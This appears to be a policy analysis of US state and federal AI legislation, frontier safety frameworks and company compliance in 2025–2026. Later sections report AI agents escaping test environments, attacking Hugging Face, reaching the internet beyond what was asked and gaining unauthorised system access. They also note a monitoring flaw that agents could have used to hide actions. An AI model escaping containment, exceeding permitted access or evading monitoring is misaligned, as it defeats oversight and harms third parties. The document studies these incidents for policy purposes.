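Even counts of chatbot bills vary widely. The Free State Foundation found 22 in March 2026, while Brennen counted more than 100 by July. Legislative sessions were further along by July, but a difference that large probably also reflects different definitions of a chatbot bill.

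Future risks receive very little attention, measured by their share of bills. The 2.9% for frontier models amounts to six or seven bills. Gluck and colleagues put another 5.4% in a separate "AI safety" category, and even if every one of those bills dealt with catastrophes, the total would be only 8.3%.

California and New York nevertheless enacted the first two frontier laws in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047, and Illinois followed in 2026. In the same period, states passed hundreds of laws on other AI subjects. If those laws reduced lawmakers' willingness to regulate AI, they didn't reduce it enough to stop the first frontier laws from passing.

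Frontier bills also became law more often than other bills. Two of the six or seven introduced in 2025 were enacted, compared with about 9% of the whole sample. That is too few bills to establish a rate, and both states had earlier work to draw on, because New York's drafters could build on California's SB 1047 and California's were making a second attempt.

Bill counts also understate the attention that frontier models get. Each state needs its own criminal law to punish people for making sexual deepfakes, so all fifty may pass similar laws. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a law in one large state can change what they do everywhere. OpenAI has called this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Few deepfake bills draw in people and companies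 as prominent as Nancy Pelosi, OpenAI and Meta, as SB 1047 did. Because some bills take up far more time than others, hours of committee time would be a better measure of attention than the number of bills.

Broad laws on automated decisions, which deal with present harms, most clearly lost ground in these figures. Of the high-risk bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, 19 never moved past introduction. Brennen describes 2026 as the year of a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection". Chatbots rose to near the top of the agenda after lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers. If one AI issue crowded out another in the states, it was most likely children's safety that displaced discrimination.

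### Six states compared

If laws on present harms prevented frontier laws, states with laws on present harms should have no frontier laws. The table lists an early law on present harms for each of six states. Some of these states have older laws on narrower subjects.

| State | Early law on present harms | Frontier law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Rules on election deepfakes, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
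| New York | Safeguards for companion chatbots, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
| Illinois | Limits on AI in therapy, 2025 | SB 315, 2026 |
| Colorado | AI Act, 2024, replaced before it took effect | None |
| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act, 2025 | None |
| Utah | AI Policy Act, 2024 | None |

All three states with a frontier law had first passed a law on present harms, so the earlier law did not prevent the later one. Colorado, Texas and Utah also regulated present harms but have not passed a frontier law. The table is therefore consistent with early laws helping, hindering or making no difference to the passage of frontier laws.

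One reason is that every state in it has a law on present harms. Adding more states would hardly help, because 46 states enacted some kind of AI law in 2025 alone.

Another explanation is that some legislatures may be more willing to regulate technology companies, and so tend to pass both kinds of law even if neither influences the other. Democrats control California, New York and Illinois, but they also control Colorado, so party doesn't explain everything. The long fight over Colorado's AI Act might explain why that state differs, but so might the lack of a sponsor as persistent as Scott Wiener.

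A better test would compare states where a law on present harms narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. Colorado and Virginia are close to such a pair. Colorado's governor signed a bill on high-risk AI systems in 2024. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, while Colorado was rewriting its act, Virginia enacted a law on independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it among laws that affect AI developers.

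A reliable test of the diversion claim would need many pairs of states like this one. Virginia had no high-risk law to repair, and a supporter of the claim could say this left it free to take up a new subject. But Virginia had also changed governors, and neither state has passed a frontier law.

### What gets a legislator's attention

One large experiment has tested what makes state legislators take an interest in AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 legislators, nearly all of those in office. They sent the emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

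Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, or one about competition with China. Others gave expert information and linked to a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the message stressed economic and geopolitical questions or social and ethical ones. They measured whether the legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

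Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, not the share of legislators who responded. Stories did at least as well as expert information, even though many people had assumed that legislators would need technical expertise most on a subject like AI. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones in both parties.

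This helps explain the bill counts. A wrongful arrest, a faked photograph or a child's suicide gives advocates a story with a named victim, and until recently they had no such story about future risks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a true story about loss of control, and members of Congress soon cited it when they announced bills.

Another result is more directly relevant to the diversion claim. In their later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers report that legislators were significantly more likely to engage if their state had not yet legislated on AI. Legislators in states with AI laws may have felt that their state had already dealt with the subject, which would be a form of false assurance. Or they may have already known the basics and seen no need for an introductory webinar. The experiment can't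 show which explanation is right because the researchers could not randomly assign states to have AI laws.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. California and New York have well-resourced legislatures, which is another reason to expect them to pass both kinds of law.

None of the messages seems to have been about catastrophes, and a click is only weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. But because the researchers chose at random which legislators would read about the wrongful arrest, they could still use the records to check whether that group later sponsored more or fewer frontier bills than the control group. The effect of one email would probably be too small to detect after several years, but a similar experiment with repeated briefings might find an effect.

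### Pressure from Washington

Federal officials have also influenced which subjects the states take up. In 2025, Republican senators tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget, but the Senate rejected it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge in court any state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The White House published a framework for a national standard in March 2026, after two attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

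The order listed subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres. States then moved towards those subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have contributed, though he notes that both subjects would probably have attracted a lot of attention anyway. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109.

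A shift from frontier models to children's chatbots can therefore look like crowding out when political pressure caused it. Suppose a legislator drops a frontier bill because the state might lose broadband money, and introduces a chatbot bill because the order permits it. The legislator would have dropped the frontier bill even without the chatbot bill.

However, the threat to broadband money doesn't clearly explain which states passed AI laws. States without a new AI law by July had more of this money at stake, an average of about $921 million compared with $742 million for states that had one. Brennen calculated that this difference would reverse once California enacted a law, which it did in September.

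The campaign against state laws also shows how a law on present harms can hurt a frontier law. Hayden reports that the administration defends its framework by pointing to "woke" state laws, and names as examples Colorado's AI Act, which was about discrimination, and New York's RAISE Act, which is about catastrophes. Officials who dislike one can use it to discredit the other, and calling both "AI legislation" makes this easier. But the administration has also opposed state frontier laws in their own right, so the RAISE Act would have been a target anyway.

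### What Congress did

In Congress, bills on present harms have gone further than bills on future risks. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a critical survey in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the main bills as of spring 2026. The DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in January. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had 12 co-sponsors from both parties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before release, had one co-sponsor. That summer, the Senate Commerce Committee also approved a bill on children's privacy with chatbots, according to Fair Observer's *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*.

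But the same people often work on both kinds of bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced both the GUARD Act and the Risk Evaluation Act, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, co-sponsored both. Their worry about children using chatbots evidently did not replace worry about frontier models. The difference in co-sponsors more likely reflects how much easier it is to agree on protecting children.

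Lawmakers introduced two bills on future risks on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down, and would let senior federal officials order a shutdown. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at Harvard, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public sign that AI companies hold anything like fire drills for a shutdown. A legally required shutdown mechanism would be much more useful if someone tested it.

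The FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. Larger developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill also has a much wider reporting rule than SB 53. Four kinds of event would count as critical safety incidents, and three of them need not hurt anyone:

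- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this
- a developer loses control of a model

SB 53 adds a condition to each of these, either that it caused death or injury or that it raised the risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control if one of the models exceeded the compute threshold. It would have had 72 hours to report, while SB 53 allows 15 days.

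The bill's main parts come from a discussion draft published about seven weeks before the attack, so the attack can't have inspired the whole bill. The draft allowed 15 days for reports, and the attack may have persuaded the sponsors to shorten that deadline. Like SB 53, the bill would not give officials the power to demand documents about an incident, so they would depend on the company's own account.

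Neither bill had received a committee vote by late August, according to Mother Jones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the magazine that urgency had grown over the summer, but not enough to overcome partisan gridlock. In September, the House had one week left in session before the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Other members announced more bills that month, including one to permanently ban superintelligence, and senators were revising an AI safety bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023.

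Trump denied the danger, and Johnson asked for time. Neither argued that existing rules already controlled the danger. If laws on hiring software or deepfakes had reassured politicians about catastrophic risks, opponents of the new bills would probably have mentioned those laws, and there is little sign that they did.

### New laws in Illinois and California

The states acted faster. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It follows the frontier AI laws in California and New York and adds yearly third-party audits, beginning in 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar laws but endorsed this one, according to Engine. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

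Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September. It requires a state agency to write rules for independent verification organisations, including standards for their qualifications and their independence from AI companies. A related law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, they will have to register, meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years, as Mondaq reports.

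Neither of these two laws makes frontier developers hire an auditor, a requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. But they fit the stepping-stone claim better than anything else the states have done. The verification organisations can check AI systems of any kind, and California now requires child safety audits for companion chatbots, which should give auditors paid work. If a later law requires audits of frontier models, the state will already have a way to decide who may carry them out. New York City had no such system when it began requiring audits of hiring software.

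An auditor who is good at testing chatbots for children may know nothing about loss of control. Auditing these chatbots would help prepare for regulating future risks mostly in administrative ways, through registration, independence rules and record-keeping, and the technical skill would have to come from somewhere else.

### Templates and reasons to wait

American lawmakers borrow heavily from each other's AI legislation, mostly within the same subject. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both built on SB 1047, and Illinois built on those two. The FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's compute threshold and many of its terms. Most of the 14 chatbot laws from 2026 build on those California and New York passed in 2025. Colorado's AI Act failed in its own state, but Gluck and colleagues find its idea of "high-risk" systems in later laws in Utah and Montana.

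Few frontier laws have copied from laws on present harms. Connecticut covered present harms and frontier AI in one act, but its frontier provision, on whistleblowers, came from the laws of California and New York. The stepping-stone claim is therefore well supported for frontier laws leading to stronger frontier laws, but there is much less evidence that a hiring or deepfake law leads to a frontier law.

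State laws have also become a reason for Congress to act. Companies that face different rules in several states have reason to want a single national one. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In exchange, developers would accept federal duties that are stricter in some respects, which they would have less reason to do without the state laws.

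The same provision is also a risk, because states could no longer fix weaknesses in those areas themselves. If the federal agency in charge were as passive as New York City's department was about hiring audits, nobody else could step in. A state legislator who expects Congress to take over may also see little point in improving a state law. That delay would come from the prospect of a federal law rather than from comfort with an existing one.

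### Two complaints

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes have opposed laws meant to prevent them. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds this puzzling. His examples are Kevin Frazier, who opposed the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who criticised SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. All three accept that AI could cause large disasters and that narrow laws are needed to prevent them.

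The critics say that the bills contain vague terms, that state regulators lack resources, and that fines hit small companies harder. Salib doesn't think these criticisms are wrong, but he replies that they apply to nearly every law. The two bills did better than most on these points, since they covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, let the companies choose their own safety measures, and did not allow private lawsuits. He thought that rejecting the bills would lead to a worse law or to none.

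Salib also thought that a first state law couldn't create a patchwork, and that other states could easily copy it. So far he has been right, but the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident also gives his opponents some support. States that copy the first law copy its mistakes too, so the quality of that law matters more than Salib allows.

His prediction that Congress would not act soon has also held up, at least through the summer of 2026. But he did not foresee how far the Trump administration would go without Congress. By July the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, according to Brennen.

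If Salib is right, laws on frontier AI have had trouble partly because people who fear disaster disagree about how to write them. They would still disagree if no legislature had ever regulated hiring software.

An essay in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 made the opposite complaint, that laws against disasters don't address everyday harms. This is true of the frontier laws. SB 53, for example, does nothing for a job applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects.

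The complaint that frontier laws displace protections against today's harms doesn't describe American lawmaking as a whole well. In the first half of 2026, states passed 14 chatbot laws and at least six that restrict how health insurers use AI. The complaint fits discrimination law better, since protections there shrank as frontier laws spread. But Colorado weakened its AI Act without ever passing a frontier law, so a frontier law can't have displaced the protections there. Gluck and colleagues blame opposition from industry and free-market groups, who warned that broad laws would hold back innovation.

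In a more careful version of the complaint, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that if AI safety comes to mean preventing extinction, the public may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and practical lawmakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction. Balint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. So the narrow meaning did not dominate research by then, though it may still have influenced hearings and newspapers.

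Kasirzadeh wants laws to target specific, observable failures and to borrow from fields such as aviation and medicine, where companies monitor their products continuously. That would suit both sides of this dispute, since one office could collect reports of chatbots that encourage self-harm and of small failures of control.

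## What AI companies did as rules arrived

Future risks may depend more on how the few companies that train frontier models use their staff and money than on how many bills a legislature passes. Between 2024 and 2026, these companies made voluntary safety promises, then came under laws based partly on those promises, and then had their AI agents escape from tests.

These laws deal mostly with future risks. They can show how AI companies react to regulation, but the best evidence on what a law about present harms costs a company comes from data protection law.

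### How a rule could change a company's priorities

A law can make a company's safety promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a company could publish a safety framework and ignore it without breaking any frontier AI law. If enforcement works, we should see companies taking expensive steps because their frameworks require them, or authorities penalising companies that don't. But if the state can sue a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less, so it might weaken its framework when a law is about to cover it.

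A rule can also move staff from safety research, such as studying how models deceive people, to compliance work, such as writing reports for a regulator. Checking whether this happens would require each team's headcount and budget before and after the rule, which companies rarely publish. If the compliance staff came from product development instead, safety research would not lose staff.

The legal minimum can also become the most a company will do. A manager who wants an extra test may lose the argument once a lawyer points out that the law doesn't require it. Showing that this has happened would require an example of a company that did more than the minimum before the law passed, cut back to the minimum afterward, and had no other good reason to do so.

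### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company will apply particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained how the policy had worked so far. For biological weapons, the steps were roughly these:

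1. The policy sets a threshold, which is enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon.
2. Anthropic tests its models. They now pass most of the tests that are quick to run, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low.
3. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such a trial ends.
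4. Because it can't rule the danger out, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution.
5. The safeguards for this threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic activated them in May 2025.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company then decides for itself. Anthropic chose the cautious interpretation here. A company under more commercial pressure could choose the less cautious one and cite the same test results.

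A framework also can't trigger safeguards against a danger that nobody tested for. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should catch the same problem next time, but Anthropic added them only after the problem had occurred.

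OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company says it had focused on its own staff's use of frontier models and on major training runs, where it thought the risk was highest, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an evaluation. Many frameworks name broad dangers such as loss of control, but someone still has to guess where those dangers will first appear.

### From the Seoul summit to the pauses of 2026

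The table lists the main changes in order. A dash means the entry is a rule, so no company had to give a reason for it.

| Date | What happened | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve developers later did | To set out how they manage catastrophic risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards | It could not rule out that its models had reached the threshold |
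| July 2025 | The EU published its Code of Practice | – |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 took effect | – |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards too hard for one company to achieve alone |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | To harden its defences |
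| July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model | The model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and some training for several weeks | To install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments |
| August 2026 | OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks | The escape of an unreleased model and the attack on Hugging Face |
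| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |

Companies did what the first two rows describe before SB 53 or the EU's duties for developers applied, so regulation can't have compelled them. They may have hoped that voluntary promises would prevent stricter laws, or they may have copied each other. Companies certainly influenced lawmakers afterwards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These frameworks were a kind of stepping stone to later laws, but they began as company promises rather than rules about present harms.

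### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Under the original policy, as GovAI summarises it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of non-binding public goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of Anthropic's models. Outside experts will review some of these reports.

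Competition explains this change better than regulation does. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels less strictly, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

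The timing raises the suspicion that SB 53 influenced the change, since the law had begun to hold large developers to their own frameworks less than eight weeks earlier. A promise to stop training is risky in a document that the attorney general can enforce. However, Anthropic says that it meets the new laws' requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may not have needed to change its older policy to limit its legal exposure. Having two documents creates another problem, because a company can put what the law requires in one and its more ambitious aims in the other, where a court may not be able to enforce them.

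Anthropic complained that governments had done too little. It had hoped that by the time models became this capable, governments would help coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone. Anthropic was withdrawing a promise, so it had a reason to blame others. But if its complaint is even partly true, the lack of regulation weakened this commitment, and nothing in its explanation suggests that work on complying with existing rules did.

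### Why the companies paused

The staff moves began before the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August, but Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo report that the company had started reassigning engineers in April. At about the same time, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly because of the model's hacking ability. KQED reports that a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and that the model went further than asked by finding a way to reach the wider internet.

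Mythos's capabilities explain the date better than regulation does. No major AI law took effect that April. Regulation may still have added some pressure, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure their models, and the EU would gain its power to fine them in August.

Anthropic described the move as "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that pre-training researchers moved to safeguards and security, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria first. In this case, security work displaced product development and capabilities research. Anthropic doesn't say which research it means, so some safety research may have stopped too.

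Incidents are the obvious explanation for the summer pauses. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) both connect OpenAI's August pause with its models' escape. Anthropic's pauses followed the break-ins it disclosed in July, and OODA Loop reports that some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still closed in early September, pending manual review or better monitoring. SB 53 doesn't require a company to stop training after an incident, and California's Office of Emergency Services thought the attack on Hugging Face didn't even need a report.

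OpenAI also acted on its own framework. In August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, so it required its strictest security for all work on Astra. Many training runs and tests stayed paused until they met the new standard. This is how a threshold is supposed to work, and SB 53 would have made it legally risky for OpenAI to ignore its framework. Nobody outside the company can say how much that legal risk mattered compared with the embarrassment of the attack.

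Companies made all of these pauses despite competition, which is some evidence against the argument behind version 3.0 that one company would lose too much by stopping while others continue. But the pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and the two rivals slowed down at nearly the same time, so neither lost much of its competitive position. Stopping indefinitely and alone would be a much harder choice. In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of the whole industry.

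OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to end its September pause. It resumed after having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this.

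### How well companies kept voluntary promises

Judging whether enforceable promises work better requires knowing how companies treated voluntary ones. The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including testing models, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations.

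The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point for each question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

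Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The article gives 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies average 17%.) But all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies seem to have kept promises most reliably when doing so also helped them sell a product.

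A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, but the company may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish proof, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. New York's hiring law left outsiders similarly unsure about employers that posted no audit. Some high scores also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that generate either and so had little to do.

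The study found no public evidence that even the best-scoring companies had kept all their promises when nobody had the power to check, so a law could have improved on the voluntary commitments. The study can't show what the companies would have done without those commitments.

### What changed when the promises became enforceable

SB 53's first public test came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cyber risk under its safety framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

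OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

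The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute suggests that SB 53 gives outsiders something to hold a company to, since OpenAI felt the need to say it was confident of complying with the law. It also suggests that a company can defend itself by writing the promise, interpreting it and choosing the test, because a state lawyer then has to prove that all three were unreasonable.

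A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The EU's Code calls for a changelog and requires companies to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. The question is whether companies used this freedom to promise less.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria, but mostly at a single point in time. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved.

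By Zhu's count, the version before Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 69 commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened 4 and added 26 new ones. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

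If fear of enforcement had caused the weakening, the share should have risen after SB 53 took effect, but it fell from 78% in revisions completed before 1 January 2026 to 72% in those completed later. Companies could have acted early because they expected the law, but that can't explain all of the weakening, because Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 47 of 73 commitments in October 2024, two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

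SB 53 doesn't seem to have made companies more open about their revisions either. Zhu checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. Over the whole period, they failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

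These numbers depend on a strict standard. In about half of the unidentified cases, the company mentioned the kind of commitment that had changed without saying exactly how. Counting these mentions lowers the overall figure from 64% to 30%. Zhu was the only human to classify the changes, with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, whose policies were part of the sample. Other Claude models gave similar overall results, though they often disagreed about whether a vague mention was enough. Only eight revisions came with any account, too few to tell whether the law caused the difference between the periods before and after it.

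Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. This would take a large developer very little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions showing every edit for most of its revisions, but it did not do so for version 3.0, its largest revision.

None of this measures whether companies do what their current frameworks say, and no public study seems to do so for SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), published before the Commission could fine anyone, judged companies' practices to be below the standard of the EU's Code of Practice. Its expert reviewers faulted companies for lacking independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

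### Has the minimum become the maximum?

The Institute's finding that companies had not reached the standard in the EU's Code counts against the worry that they would do only what it requires, at least up to 2025. California's SB 53 set a lower standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said it asks little more of companies than to choose their own safety plan and be honest about it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed.

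A law that copies existing practice gives the leading companies no reason to improve, but it could stop the others from falling behind. It hasn't clearly done so yet. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Both are American and face largely the same laws, so most of the difference must come from within the companies. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last, but European rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

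Anthropic's behaviour fits the worry better in one respect, because it dropped a pledge that no law required, and what remains binding is closer to the legal minimum. Its compliance framework follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly when it describes how Anthropic will justify changes. But the same document adds a changelog that SB 53 doesn't require, and the risk reports in version 3.0 also go beyond the law. Both are evidence that Anthropic had not decided to do only the minimum.

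In August, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 that would require monitoring during training and testing, which the company was already installing without being required to. It may have wanted to raise the legal minimum to its own level because it thought this was safer, or because rivals would then have to bear the same expense. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might still be needed.

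### What data protection law cost companies

Companies often warn that compliance takes money away from other work. The best measurements of this effect come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It made companies secure personal data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches and delete data on request. The GDPR deals with a present harm, so it is closer than SB 53 to the kind of law the diversion claim is about.

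In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. They compared how European companies and similar American ones changed after the GDPR took effect. Two years on, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American trend would predict.

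The researchers then estimated how much the cost of data would have to rise to cause such a change, and how much that rise added to each company's variable production costs.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in production costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Data became much more expensive, but it is a small part of what these companies spend, so their total costs barely rose. Larger companies and those that used computing more intensively had smaller increases. For the industries as a group, the extra cost was still about €18 billion a year. The study doesn't count any harm to innovation or the benefits of privacy.

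The result suggests that a reporting law like SB 53 should be a trivial expense for a large AI developer. Such a company is big and uses enormous amounts of computing, and producing a few documents a year is less of a burden than complying with a law that covers every customer record. But the study excluded multinational companies, so it leaves out the firms most relevant here. OpenAI also said in its 2025 letter to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and that new ones often can't.

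Staff time may be a better measure than money of what compliance takes from safety research. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue needs 20 people for compliance at $500,000 each (invented numbers). They would cost $10 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. Hiring them from law firms would barely affect the company's safety research. Moving them from a safety team of 200 would take a tenth of that team, and experienced researchers are hard to replace at any salary. The GDPR study has no data on this because it measured storage and computing, not how employees spent their time.

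The study found that companies couldn't easily replace data with computing, so they used less of both when the law made data expensive. A rule that reached further into development, such as one that slowed testing, could hold up other work in a similar way. OpenAI said the new security measures it introduced after the attack required "meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

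Those delays came from OpenAI securing its systems after an attack and had little to do with SB 53's paperwork. They mostly affected the development of more powerful models. OpenAI said it was moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so that this work could resume before the rest.
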